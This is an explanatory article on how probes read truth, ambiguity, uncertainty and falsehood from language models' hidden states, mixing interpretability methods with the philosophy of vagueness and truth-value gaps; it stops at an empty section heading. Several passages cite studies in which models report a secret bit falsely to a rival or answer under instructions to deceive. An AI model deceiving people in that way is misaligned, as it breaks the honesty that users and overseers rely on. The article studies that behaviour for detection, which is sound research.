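# Ambiguity, uncertainty and falsehood in the internal representations of language models

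## How probes read a language model's hidden states

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. As it turns input text into a prediction, the network computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. Researchers extract information from these states with probes, which are small classifiers that predict some property of the text, such as whether a statement is true, using only the hidden states. They do this partly because a model's output is an unreliable guide to the information inside it. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes models that give wrong answers in a confident tone and models that fail to express facts they encode internally.

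Besides being true or false, a statement can be ambiguous, meaning that it has two or more readings, or underdetermined, meaning that the available information does not settle whether it is true. A model can also be uncertain about a statement. Both the model and a probe may fail to distinguish these conditions. Because of how probes work, the distinctions a probe draws can easily differ from those the model represents.

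### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model first splits its input into tokens: words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. "The city of Oslo is in Norway." makes about eight tokens, the last of them the period. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and the vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in a fairly small model such as Llama-3.1-8B. Each layer makes two additions to every token's vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update, leaving out some rescaling, as

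h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h_new = h′ + MLP(h′).

The attention step moves information between token positions, and the MLP, a small feed-forward network, transforms the vector at each position separately. A hidden state is the vector for one token after one layer. In a 32-layer model, the eight tokens about Oslo yield 256 hidden states, each with several thousand coordinates. Because layers add to the vector instead of replacing it, information from an early layer can persist to the end, even if no later step uses it.

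A single coordinate of a hidden state rarely has a meaning that a person could name. Much of the research assumes instead that a property corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states, along which the property varies. Barez and colleagues treat this "linear representation hypothesis" as an approximation that holds in some settings. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists several exceptions, including the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle.

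### Training a linear probe

A linear probe computes one number from a hidden state x:

score = w·x + b.

Here w is a list of weights as long as x. The product w·x is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, and the constant b sets the point where the score changes sign. For a truth probe, a positive score means "true" and a negative one "false". To train the probe, researchers run the model on labelled statements, store one hidden state for each, and choose w and b to fit the labels, without changing the model.

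Logistic regression, the most common training method, converts the score into a probability and adjusts w and b step by step until the correct labels become as probable as possible. Difference-in-means needs no search at all. It averages the hidden states of the true statements (μ₁) and of the false ones (μ₀) and takes

w = μ₁ − μ₀, with b = −w·(μ₁ + μ₀)/2,

so that the score is zero exactly halfway between the two averages.

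Logistic regression and difference-in-means can give different directions even on clean data. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, describe a case where the direction for truth is not at right angles to the direction for some unrelated feature. Logistic regression tilts w away from the unrelated feature, because this reduces interference and separates the classes better. Difference-in-means still points from the false average to the true one. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, connect the two methods with a single formula, w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), up to length. Σ describes how widely the hidden states spread within each class, and I is the identity matrix. A large λ gives the difference-in-means direction, and a small λ allows more tilt.

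Researchers also have to choose which hidden state to read. Most studies use the last token's, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last position can draw on the whole statement. Marks and Tegmark found further evidence for this choice when they ran a model on a false statement about Chicago, swapped in single hidden states from a run on a true statement about Toronto, and observed the model's TRUE or FALSE verdict. Some of the swaps that shifted the verdict were at the end of the statement, including the final punctuation. Hidden states read at the last word instead of the period sometimes reflected the word itself, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

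The exact punctuation mark seems to matter little. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found closely aligned truth directions for prompts ending in a colon and prompts ending in a period. It is less clear whether to read one token or many. Sadeghi and Becker got better separation from the last token than from the maximum over all tokens, while *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tried several combinations and chose the average over tokens, at layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B. These tuning decisions limit what a negative result can mean. A probe that finds nothing at the final period has tested only that position, and may have missed information in the hidden states of an ambiguous word earlier in the sentence.

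The choice of label matters at least as much. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a small model trained on move records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for "black piece or white piece" reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, which looked like evidence against a linear representation. When the researchers relabelled the same pieces as "mine or yours", accuracy rose to 99%, so the model did represent the information linearly, but in different terms from those the first probes used.

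### Scoring a probe

Accuracy, the share of statements that a probe labels correctly, depends on the threshold set by b. Many papers therefore report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. As Li and colleagues explain, the curve plots the rate of true positives against the rate of false positives as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value near 0 means an almost perfectly reversed ranking.

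Suppose a probe gives three true statements scores of 2.1, 0.9 and −0.2, and three false ones scores of 0.1, −1.5 and −2.4. With the threshold at zero, it classifies four of the six correctly, for an accuracy of 67%. It scores the true statement higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a true and a false statement, so its AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks the true and false statements in the test set, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.99 could still score ambiguous statements in any way.

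A probe with thousands of weights can also fit accidental patterns in its training set, so researchers test it on statements it has not seen. Transfer to a dataset with another topic or sentence structure is a harder test than held-out statements from the same template. Marks and Tegmark point out that sentences such as "Beijing is in China" tend to be true when the two names are closely associated, so a probe could rely on the association. Inserting "not" reverses this relation, so a probe would fail on the negated sentences if it tracked association instead of truth.

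Transfer can expose this kind of confusion only if the two properties differ in the new data. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game in which a model should report a secret bit correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the answer that the rules prescribe are always the same, so a probe fitted only on ally trials could be measuring either one, and more ally data would not show which. On rival trials, some of these probes ranked the truth almost perfectly backwards, although a probe fitted on both kinds of trial recovered it from the same hidden states. The hidden states still contained the truth, so the bad scores came from the choice of training data.

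A probe may also score well by learning the task itself instead of reading information already in the hidden states. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this using ELMo, an early language model. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random and used that tag wherever the word occurred, so a probe could succeed only by memorising which word had which tag. They called the gap between real and control accuracy the probe's selectivity. Two probes with nearly equal accuracy on the real task differed widely in how much they could memorise. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A larger probe, with a hidden layer, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points.

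Control tasks apply only partly to truth probes. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that they suit properties of single words and that it is unclear how to extend them to whole sentences. A probe can benefit from memorising random labels for words because the same words recur in the test set, but most sentences do not recur, so memorising their labels would not help. A control for sentences needs some other structure that does recur. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used position in a chain of reasoning steps, shuffling the real labels only among states at the same position. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat these controls by an average of 0.284 in AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were using more than position. Controls for truth probes could use sentence template or topic in the same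 way.

### Information that the model does not use

A probe that passes all these tests shows that a property can be decoded from the hidden state, but the model may not use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, demonstrated this with small networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from one such network with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same type of network trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of the tense information came from pretrained word vectors. When the researchers started from random vectors instead, accuracy for that type of network fell to about 61%.

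To learn whether a model uses a property, researchers have to change the hidden state and watch the output. One way, called amnesic probing, is to delete the probe's direction from x. Belinkov describes work by Elazar and colleagues in which removing properties that probes decoded well could do little harm to the model's word predictions. Barez and colleagues warn that an unchanged output does not prove the model ignores the deleted information, because it may hold a second copy elsewhere.

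Steering adds a direction to the hidden state. While the model runs, the researcher replaces the hidden state x with x + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the strength, and checks whether the output shifts as expected. The direction can come from a probe, but a direction that classifies well does not always steer well. Marks and Tegmark added truth directions to the hidden states of false statements and measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labels them true as confidently as it labels true statements. On LLaMA-2-13B, with directions derived from statements about cities, the logistic regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference-in-means direction 0.77, although the two classified the test statements about equally well. Sadeghi and Becker found the same tendency in three newer models. With side effects on unrelated text held fixed, the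 directions that worked best for steering were closer to difference-in-means than those that worked best for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. Successful steering is evidence that v influences the output, but it does not show that v represents a single property, since adding v may change several at once.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each of a language model's hidden states as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers name it by looking at the texts that activate it. Lee and colleagues mention the best-known example, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Increasing its activation made the model write about the bridge.

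Sparse autoencoder features can also show in more detail what a probe reads. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined a published truth probe on Gemma-2-9B. It ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder once by how closely they aligned with the probe's weights and once by how sensitive the model's True or False answer was to them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings, so most of the features closest to the probe's direction were not the ones that the answer was most sensitive to. Removing features that ranked high in both flipped up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The experiment covers a single model under instructions to answer deceptively, so the exact percentages may not hold in other settings.

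### A toy space with three coordinates

Real hidden states have too many coordinates to picture, but three are enough to show how a probe can fail to distinguish conditions that a model represents differently. In this example, the first coordinate represents truth, the second represents how familiar the subject matter is, and the third represents ambiguity. True statements in the probe's training set average (1, 1, 0) and false ones average (−1, 0.6, 0). The false statements are slightly less familiar, plausibly because a sentence like "Oslo is in Norway" appears in far more texts than "Oslo is in Peru". None of the training statements is ambiguous.

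Difference-in-means gives w = (2, 0.4, 0). The midpoint between the averages is (0, 0.8, 0), so b = −0.32. The average true statement scores +2.08 and the average false one scores −2.08. The probe appears to work very well on data like these.

One new statement concerns something the model has never encountered and is at (0, 0, 0). Another is familiar but ambiguous and is at (0, 1, 1).

| Statement | Position | Score | Probe's label |
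|---|---|---|---|
| Average true | (1, 1, 0) | +2.08 | true |
| Average false | (−1, 0.6, 0) | −2.08 | false |
| Unfamiliar | (0, 0, 0) | −0.32 | false |
| Ambiguous | (0, 1, 1) | +0.08 | true |

Neither new statement has a truth component, so the probe labels them by familiarity, which received a small weight only because it happened to differ between the training classes. Ambiguity received no weight because it never varied in training, so a statement at (0, 1, 100) would also score +0.08. The space still separates the conditions, and a second probe that read only the third coordinate would identify the ambiguous statement.

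Removing familiarity from the truth probe does not solve the problem. With w = (2, 0, 0) and b = 0, both new statements score exactly zero, so the probe cannot distinguish the unfamiliar one from the ambiguous one. Treating all scores near zero as "unsure" also groups the two together, and with the original weights it can miss ambiguous statements. An ambiguous statement about something extremely familiar, at (0, 6, 1), scores +2.08, the same as the average true statement. Training a probe on two classes does not determine how it will score a third.

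A similar error occurs in real models. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) tested a difference-in-means probe on statements meant to count as neither true nor false for the model. It added a calibration step to flag any statement outside the probe's confident range, but most of these statements fell inside that range, and the probe labelled them true or false. The obvious remedy is to give the probe a third class, as *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) does by computing separate averages for true, false and neither. This helps with the added class, but in the toy space, a probe that assigns each new statement to the nearest of the true, false and ambiguous averages still labels the unfamiliar statement at (0, 0, 0) as false.

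## What separates false, uncertain, ambiguous and underdetermined statements

A probe that assigns each statement to the nearest of several averages gives it exactly one label. But falsehood, uncertainty, ambiguity and underdetermination can occur together, because they are properties of different things.

A sentence can express one or more propositions, which are its readings. A reading is false if it describes the world as being a way that it is not. A model is uncertain about a reading if it gives neither the reading nor its negation a probability near one. A sentence is ambiguous in a context if it has more than one reading there, so the same sentence may be ambiguous in one conversation but not in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) notes that propositions are presumably never ambiguous, since they are already meanings. Whether a statement is underdetermined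 depends on its meaning and on which information counts as available.

"A bat is a kind of fish" is ambiguous, since a bat can be an animal or a club, and it is false on both readings. "The thousandth prime number is 7,917" has one reading, which is false because 7,917 is divisible by 3. A model that has not memorised the primes might still give it a probability near 0.5. The model would then be uncertain about the statement, but the statement would not be underdetermined, since a calculation settles it. "An even number of people crossed London Bridge on 3 May 1750" is presumably either true or false, but it is underdetermined because no surviving record is likely to show which. This is so even if an overconfident model gives it a probability of 0.99.

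Datasets that allow one label per statement hide these combinations. If annotators label the sentence about bats and fish "ambiguous", a truth probe that scores it as false counts as wrong, although the sentence is false on both readings. If most sentences in the ambiguous class are false on every reading, a probe for ambiguity can also succeed by detecting falsehood. The label "uncertain" has to come from the model under study, so it may be wrong for the next model. It would be safer to record the readings of each sentence, the truth value of each reading and the model's probability for each reading separately.

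### Telling ambiguity from vagueness and missing context

A sentence can fit different situations without being ambiguous, though people often call a sentence ambiguous when it merely leaves something open. *Ambiguity Tests and How to Fail Them* (Zwicky and Sadock, 1975) contrasts "They saw her duck" with "My sister is the Ruritanian Secretary of State". In the first sentence, "duck" can mean a bird or a movement, and the two readings have almost nothing in common. The second leaves open whether the sister is older or younger than the speaker, whether she is left-handed and whether she took office recently, but it has a single meaning that fits all these situations. Linguists call this "lack of specification" or "generality".

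One test for ambiguity is whether a word can be used in a sentence that seems to contradict itself but can be true. "That bank isn't a bank" can be true of a riverside, so "bank" is ambiguous. Although aunts can be on the mother's or the father's side, "She is an aunt but she isn't an aunt" is a contradiction, so "aunt" is general and not ambiguous.

Identity tests use shortened sentences in which one phrase applies twice and must have the same meaning both times. "Morton tossed down his lunch" can mean that Morton ate it quickly or threw it on the ground. "Morton and Oliver tossed down their lunches" can mean that both men ate or that both threw, but except as a joke it cannot mean that one ate and the other threw, so Zwicky and Sadock conclude that the first sentence is ambiguous. In contrast, "My sister is the Ruritanian Secretary of State and a prominent composer" is natural even if she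 has held office for years and became prominent as a composer last week. "My sister is the Ruritanian Secretary of State" therefore leaves unspecified how long she has held the office.

These tests can miss a real ambiguity or suggest one that doesn't exist. "Dog" can mean any canine or only a male one. The general meaning includes the specific one, so "I saw a dog, and so did Harold" is acceptable whatever the sexes of the two animals, and the identity test cannot reveal the second meaning. The contradiction test can, because "That dog isn't a dog" makes sense when the animal is female. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on ambiguity also describes words that sound ambiguous in an identity test but probably are not. "James and Jane want to meet a tall man" is slightly odd if James has philosophers in mind and Jane has jockeys, but most theorists would say that "tall" has one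 meaning and takes its standard of comparison from the context.

"Tall" is also vague, meaning that it has borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes vagueness from ambiguity, which a speaker can resolve by choosing a meaning. Someone who uses the word "child" can explain that they meant a young person rather than somebody's offspring. They cannot settle whether a particular teenager is a child by saying they meant anyone under eighteen, because that is not one of the word's literal meanings.

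Some borderline cases are relative, meaning that further inquiry could settle them. For example, a boy may look borderline obese, but measuring his body mass index may settle the question. The statement that he is obese is then underdetermined only until he is measured. In an absolute borderline case, no possible inquiry would help.

A sentence can also lack context. "I am hungry" has one meaning, but it expresses a different proposition for each speaker, and a reader who does not know the speaker cannot tell which. Machine-learning researchers usually count such cases as ambiguous. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses "Who is the president of this country?" as its standard example, and *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) uses "Who won the championship in 2024?" Neither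 question contains a word with two relevant senses. This broad usage suits a chatbot that has to decide whether to ask the user for details. It is riskier in probing experiments, because a probe trained to detect ambiguity in words like "duck" and "bank" may not respond to a missing country or date.

### Failed reference and truth-value gaps

"The present king of France is bald" has a clear enough meaning and needs no further context, but France has no king. Russell (1905), in *On Denoting*, held that every statement of this form is false because it implies that there is exactly one such king. Strawson objected in 1950 that a speaker who utters the sentence takes the king's existence for granted and does not assert it. Cohen (2008) explains that, in Strawson's view, the sentence is meaningful, but anyone who has used it in the past two centuries has produced something neither true nor false,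 which philosophers call a truth-value gap.

On Strawson's account, "The king of France is bald" presupposes that France has a king. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011), one sentence presupposes another if the second is true whenever the first is either true or false. "The king of France is not bald" has the same presupposition, so if France has no king, both sentences are gaps, meaning they are neither true nor false. Negating a false sentence produces a true one, but negating a gap normally produces another gap. The exception is when a speaker uses "not" to reject the presupposition, as in "The tarts were not stolen by the knave: there is no knave."

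Intuitions about such sentences vary. PhilPapers' *Presuppositional Account of Descriptions* points out that a truth-value gap seems much less plausible for "The King of France is sitting in that chair", which most people would probably call false if they could see that the chair was empty. Russell thought that little depended on whether we call such sentences false or neither true nor false, and he replied to Strawson that how to use the word "false" here is "purely a verbal question" (quoted in Tensmeyer's *Truth and Logical Structure in Strawson's Early Work*). If so, a probe that labels the sentence false may conflict only with a dataset's labelling convention.

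A theory with gaps also needs rules for longer sentences that contain them. The logician Stephen Kleene devised two sets of rules. The weak rules make the whole sentence a gap if any part is a gap. The strong rules give the whole sentence a truth value if the parts without gaps determine one. Consider "If there is a knave, then the knave stole the tarts" in a kingdom with no knave. The second half is a gap, but the first half is false, and in standard logic a false first half makes a conditional true. The sentence is therefore true under the strong rules and a gap under the weak rules. The strong rules fit ordinary usage better here, because someone who says this sentence does not assume that there is a knave.

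Gaps are also a popular way to treat vagueness. Supervaluationists consider every acceptable way of making a vague word precise. A sentence is true if it comes out true on all of them, false if it comes out false on all of them, and otherwise a gap. Epistemicists reject gaps and hold that "tall" has an exact boundary that nobody can locate, so that vagueness is a form of ignorance. If Stoop is a borderline case of "tall", the accounts give these results:

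| Account | Stoop is tall | Stoop is tall or not tall | Stoop is tall and not tall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Kleene | gap | gap | gap |
| Supervaluation | gap | true | false |
| Epistemicism | true or false, but unknowable | true | false |

Supervaluation preserves the standard verdicts in the last two columns, but it also makes "There is a day on which a child stops being a child" true, even though no particular day makes it true. The sentence is true because, on every precise version of "child", there is some day on which a person stops being one. Accounts that place a zone of gaps between the true and the false face another difficulty, because the zone needs edges, and these seem no easier to locate than a single boundary.

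Glanzberg (2004), in *Against Truth-Value Gaps*, develops an idea of Michael Dummett's to object to truth-value gaps of every kind. On this view, an assertion is meant to convey that something is the case, and it either does so or does not, which leaves nothing for a third value to describe. Some practices, such as betting, do have three outcomes. If rain stops a match, a bet on the winner is void and both sides get their money back. Glanzberg finds no comparable third outcome for assertions.

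Defenders of truth-value gaps can answer with examples, such as Scott Soames's invented word "smidget". Anyone four feet tall or less is a smidget, and anyone five feet tall or more is not. These rules do not cover a man who is four feet six inches tall, so on Soames's account the statement that he is a smidget is neither true nor false. Glanzberg replies that this still does not explain how being "neither" would bear on whether an assertion succeeds. He thinks apparent gaps are better explained as attempts at assertion that fail to express any proposition.

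Rumfitt (1998), in *Presupposition*, separates statements that lack a truth value from uses of a sentence that make no statement. Theorists who accept a third truth value may need more than one, because Spector (2015), in *Multivalent Semantics for Vagueness and Presupposition*, argues that vagueness and failed presupposition behave too differently to share one. A dataset's "neither" label could therefore cover a statement without a truth value, a sentence that fails to express a proposition, or a statement with an ordinary truth value that the model does not know.

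### How much uncertainty comes from the reading

A model's probability that a statement is true can be near 0.5 for several reasons. Information theory offers a way to isolate the part that comes from not knowing the reading. Let Y be the truth value and R the reading that the speaker intends. If the model gives truth a probability of p, its uncertainty about Y, measured in bits, is the entropy

H(Y) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

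The entropy is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and falls to 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. It splits exactly into two parts:

H(Y) = I(Y;R) + H(Y|R).

The first part, I(Y;R), is the mutual information between truth value and reading, which is the average amount by which the entropy would fall if the model learned which reading the speaker intended. The second part, H(Y|R), is the average entropy that would remain. Hou and colleagues apply the same equation to questions, with answers in place of truth values and clarifications in place of readings.

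Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to the statement about the thousandth prime. H(Y) is then 1 bit. The statement has only one reading, so learning the reading would not change the probability. I(Y;R) is therefore 0, and H(Y|R) is 1 bit.

Now suppose that the model considers both readings of "Bats have wings" equally likely. It gives the animal reading a 0.99 probability of truth and the club reading 0.01. The overall probability is (0.99 + 0.01)/2 = 0.5, so H(Y) is again 1 bit. Once the model knows the reading, whichever it is, the remaining entropy is

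−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.014 + 0.066 ≈ 0.08 bits.

Subtracting this from 1 leaves about 0.92 bits for I(Y;R). Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the reading, so a model that learned the reading would be almost sure of the truth value.

Both readings of "A bat is a kind of fish" might have a 0.01 probability of being true. The model is uncertain which reading the speaker intends, but the sentence is almost certainly false either way. Because the probability is the same for both readings, the mutual information between the answer and the reading, I(Y;R), is 0. Nahum and colleagues prove that this holds whenever every reading leads to the same probabilities for the answers, however uncertain the model is about the reading. They mention a question about the world's tallest building, which may have the same answer whether one measures to the tip or to the highest occupied floor.

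Measuring the ambiguity itself requires H(R), the entropy of the reading, which is 1 bit for two equally likely readings. Nahum and colleagues also prove that I(Y;R) equals H(R) if each reading fixes a single answer and no two readings share an answer. With only "true" and "false" as answers, at most two readings can meet this condition. Three equally likely readings have an entropy of about 1.58 bits, but learning the truth value can give at most 1 bit of information about which reading is meant.

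So far Y has had two values, but we can add a third, "none", for a statement that is neither true nor false. For "The present king of France is bald", a model might give probabilities of 0.01 to true, 0.01 to false and 0.98 to none. The entropy is only about 0.16 bits, so the model is nearly certain that the statement has no truth value. But a score that compares only true with false gives 0.01/(0.01 + 0.01) = 0.5, the same as for the prime number. If the sentence expresses no proposition at all, as Glanzberg's approach would suggest, it has no reading for R to represent, and the formula applies only if we add a further value for "no reading".

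| Statement | True against false | H(Y) | I(Y;R) | H(Y\|R) | H(R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The thousandth prime number is 7,917 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Bats have wings | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1 |
| A bat is a kind of fish | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 | 1 |
| The present king of France is bald | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |

A probe that outputs only the number in the second column gives three of these statements the same score, even if the model represents the other quantities separately. The model itself can also fail to represent the difference. The entropies in the table are calculated from the model's own probabilities, so if it assigns all its probability to the animal reading of "Bats have wings", H(R) is 0 even though the sentence is ambiguous.

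### Whether ambiguity is aleatoric

Researchers often divide uncertainty into two types. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what a model has not learned, and better training can reduce it. For example, a model that cannot do arithmetic is uncertain about 2 + 3. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the task itself, for instance from a random process, and remains however well the model learns. Hou and colleagues count ambiguity as aleatoric, since even an expert on politics cannot name the president of an unspecified country. They therefore treat the mutual information as aleatoric uncertainty and suggest using the remaining entropy to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

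The second step assumes that ambiguity is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the result departs from the usual definition. For example, "The next toss of this fair coin will land heads" has one reading and a probability of 0.5, so it has the same entropies as the prime-number statement, with the full bit in H(Y|R). But that bit is aleatoric uncertainty for the coin toss and epistemic uncertainty for the prime number.

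The equation also does not determine which term is epistemic and which is aleatoric. A common method trains several models from different random starting points and compares their predictions. The same decomposition works with the choice of model in place of R. The mutual information then measures disagreement between the models, which researchers treat as epistemic, and the remaining entropy is the aleatoric part. Hou and colleagues point out that their own method assigns the labels the other way round.

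A simpler reason to dispute calling ambiguity aleatoric is that a clarifying question can remove it. Hou and colleagues describe uncertainty from ambiguity as irreducible, but advise users to make ambiguous queries more concrete. Nahum and colleagues likewise describe aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible and recommend asking for clarification. These positions are consistent if "irreducible" means only that more training would not help. During a conversation, though, the user knows the intended reading and the model does not, which looks like ordinary missing knowledge. Nahum and colleagues cite work by Kirchhof and colleagues and by Ahdritz and colleagues that reconsiders the distinction for language tasks.

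Specifying what would remove the uncertainty is more informative. The user can explain which kind of bat they meant, but can supply the thousandth prime only if they know it or work it out. If Stoop is an absolute borderline case of "tall", no one can say whether Stoop is tall.

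## Truth and falsehood: what truth probes find

Most experiments on truth probes use statements that have one reading and an undisputed truth value. If a probe has trouble with these statements, vagueness, failed reference and missing context cannot be the cause.

### A classifier for true and false sentences

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) argue that a model that predicts text well should represent whether the sentence it has just read is true, because a sentence's truth affects what text is likely to follow. After the false sentence "The sun orbits the Earth", a text is likely to add that this is a misconception from the past, whereas after "The Earth orbits the sun", it is more likely to go on to other planets.

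To test this, Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and general science. They made most of them from tables of facts. For example, they could turn the true sentence "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" into the false "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34" by using a value from another row. Their probe was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it could learn more complex boundaries than a linear probe. They always tested it on a topic left out of training. With the best layer of each model, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama-2-7B. Accuracy varied widely by topic. On Llama-2-7B, it was 92% for cities but only 69% for elements. Prompting OPT-6.7B to judge whether a sentence was true, after five labelled examples, gave 54% accuracy.

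The probe did worse on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7B had written and three human judges had fact-checked. Its accuracy was 64% at the best layer, partly because it labelled about 70% of the sentences true. Raising the threshold for "true" from 0.5 to about 0.88 increased accuracy to 71%. Azaria and Mitchell suspected that many of these sentences had a less definite truth value. For example, all three judges marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, although it is true in winter. The sentence is ambiguous in the broad sense common in machine learning, because it does not mention a season.

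Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, repeated the experiment and got almost the same figures, including 83% for Llama-2-7B. But they objected that random swaps produce absurd falsehoods, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", which a model would hardly ever write. They therefore built one dataset with false statements that the model was more likely to generate, and another from the model's own answers to questions. The original findings held up only in part, and transferring the probes to text generated by the model remained difficult.

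### Searching for consistency without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022), which appeared a few months before Azaria and Mitchell's paper, proposed a way to find truth without labels. Labels come from people, who may share a misconception or be unable to check an answer. The paper's method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), relies instead on the logical fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values.

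CCS turns each yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", into a pair of texts, x+ with the answer "Yes" and x− with the answer "No". It records a hidden state for each text. It then subtracts the average "Yes" state from all the "Yes" states and the average "No" state from all the "No" states, so that a probe cannot simply detect which word comes last. A linear probe converts each result into a probability of truth, p(x+) or p(x−). Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average over all pairs of

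[p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² + min(p(x+), p(x−))².

The squared bracket measures inconsistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A useless probe that gives every text 0.5 would also make it zero. The other term prevents this by penalizing the probe unless at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero. Burns and colleagues compare this term to the law of excluded middle, which holds that every statement is either true or false.

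| p(x+) | p(x−) | Inconsistency | Lack of confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Two scores of 0.5 are perfectly consistent, and they would be right for a model that had no idea of the answer. But they still give a loss of 0.25, so training favours any change to the probe that moves uncertain pairs towards true or false. If neither "The present king of France is bald" nor its negation is true (a truth-value gap), the natural scores are 0 and 0, and the loss is four times as high as for complete uncertainty.

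The probe can also lower its loss without learning anything. Suppose it gives a pair scores of +0.2 and −0.2, which convert to probabilities of about 0.55 and 0.45. The loss is then about 0.20. Multiplying the probe's weights by ten changes the probabilities to 0.88 and 0.12 and reduces the loss to about 0.014, but does not change the direction. A CCS probability of 0.88 is therefore poor evidence that the model is confident. Burns and colleagues leave calibration and questions without clear-cut answers to future work, and a later extension of CCS adds a way to detect uncertainty.

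The researchers tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets, which covered tasks such as judging film reviews and completing stories. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for logistic regression trained on labels. These averages leave out one model that had trained on most of the test datasets. The CCS figure slightly overstates the method's accuracy, because the loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true" and the researchers counted whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy on each test set.

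In one experiment, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. They noticed that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from the unfamiliar prompt rather than from the model giving answers it internally represented as false. CCS was robust only with hidden states from UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the input. With states from the decoder, which writes the answer, its accuracy dropped from 81.0% to 73.5%.

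The loss doesn't refer to truth, so any property that exactly one text in each pair has would satisfy it equally well, such as being the answer most people would give. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that, once CCS has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No", it implicitly assumes that the next most prominent difference is the model's knowledge, an assumption that can be wrong.

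### Truth or plausible text

These results might reflect plausibility rather than truth, since true sentences tend to be more probable. Marks and Tegmark found that, for statements that a city is in some country, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text. For the negated statements, the correlation was −0.63, because the model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France.

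They then trained probes on nonfactual text that ended in either a model's most likely next token or its hundredth most likely. These probes worked on true and false translations of Spanish words, where truth and probability correlate at 0.95, but did worse than chance on some datasets where the correlation is negative. Probes trained on true and false comparisons of numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") classified over 95% of the translations correctly in LLaMA-2-13B and 70B. Number comparisons have little in common with Spanish vocabulary, so this is good evidence that the larger models represent something more general than either topic.

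The steering results are harder to interpret. On LLaMA-2-13B, the difference-in-means direction from city statements had a steering effect of 0.77 out of 1, which rose to 0.85 when the training set also included negated city statements. But the direction from likely and unlikely text had an effect of 0.70, even though it was trained without truth labels. Marks and Tegmark steered only on the Spanish translations, and they suggest that the high correlation between truth and probability in those statements may explain this result. Steering on negated statements would be more informative, because a direction for plausibility should then push the model's verdict the wrong way.

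### Negation and the polarity direction

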